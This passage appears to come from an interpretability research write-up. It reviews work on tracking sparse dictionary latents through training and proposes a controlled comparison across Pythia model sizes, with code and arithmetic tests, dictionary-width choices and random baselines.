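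$$x^{(t)} \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{(t)}$$

Each latent has the same strength $f_i$ at every checkpoint but a separate direction $d_i^{(t)}$ for each checkpoint $t$. If the length of its direction grows from near zero, the latent has emerged during training, and its index $i$ is the same at every checkpoint.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses shared dictionaries to compare models after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. It estimates how much each latent contributes to the correct answer at each checkpoint, which is more informative than noting when a latent first appears. The tasks are linguistic, though, and don't include code or arithmetic.

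*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows latents through the training of Pythia-160M and 410M. Its ablations suggest that the models depend on a core group of latents identifiable early in training. The paper describes its evidence as correlational and doesn't claim the pattern holds at other sizes. Both models are also too small to show what changes at 2 billion parameters.

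### A fair comparison

The Pythia models are well suited to separating the effect of size from the other explanations, because they were trained on the same text and their checkpoints are public. An experiment could compare the 160M, 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B models. Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small, so it would also show what a model that small can do after training on more code.

The dictionaries should use the same method and training text, and sit at the same relative depth, such as halfway and three quarters of the way through each model. No single width is fair to all sizes:

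| Model | Latents per dimension with 16,384 latents | Total latents at 16 per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 21 | 12,288 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 6 | 40,960 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4 | 65,536 |

The experiment would need both kinds of dictionary width, because a difference between models that appears with only one kind would suggest that the dictionary caused it. Five model sizes, two depths, two kinds of width and three training runs each (since latents vary between runs) would require 60 dictionaries. An identical set trained on the models with their starting weights would provide the random baseline.

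The tests should be the same for every model. The code tests could use the two functions that share the text after the opening bracket but should return different things, and the four-line program whose output changes when two lines are swapped. The number tests could use the range of years and sums of one-digit numbers. Each test should include an ordinary probe and an ablation of the latents that pass, with random active latents from the same layer as a control.

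It's also important to compare models on problems they all get right, because otherwise the comparison will only show that larger models are better at arithmetic. If two models can both do a sum, a difference between their latents would reveal something about how they do it.

Parts of this experiment exist already:

| Part | Closest work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Many sizes, same number of latents | *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* | tests on code and numbers |
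| Many sizes, same latents per dimension, random baseline | Heap and colleagues | causal tests |
| Copying latents at two sizes | Chen and colleagues | equal depth, problems that both models can solve |
| Latents through training | *Crosscoding Through Time* | code and arithmetic |
| Same size, with and without code in the training text | apparently none | the whole experiment |

Running the code and number tests at several checkpoints would show how much the amount of text matters. Pythia can't show the effect of the share of code, since every model in the family was trained on the same mixture. Testing that would require training two models from scratch, one on the Pile and one on a version with the GitHub files replaced by other text. Models of 160 million parameters would be enough to start with. If only the model trained on the GitHub files had latents that passed the code tests, GPT-2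 small's shallow code latents would probably be due more to its training data than to its size.
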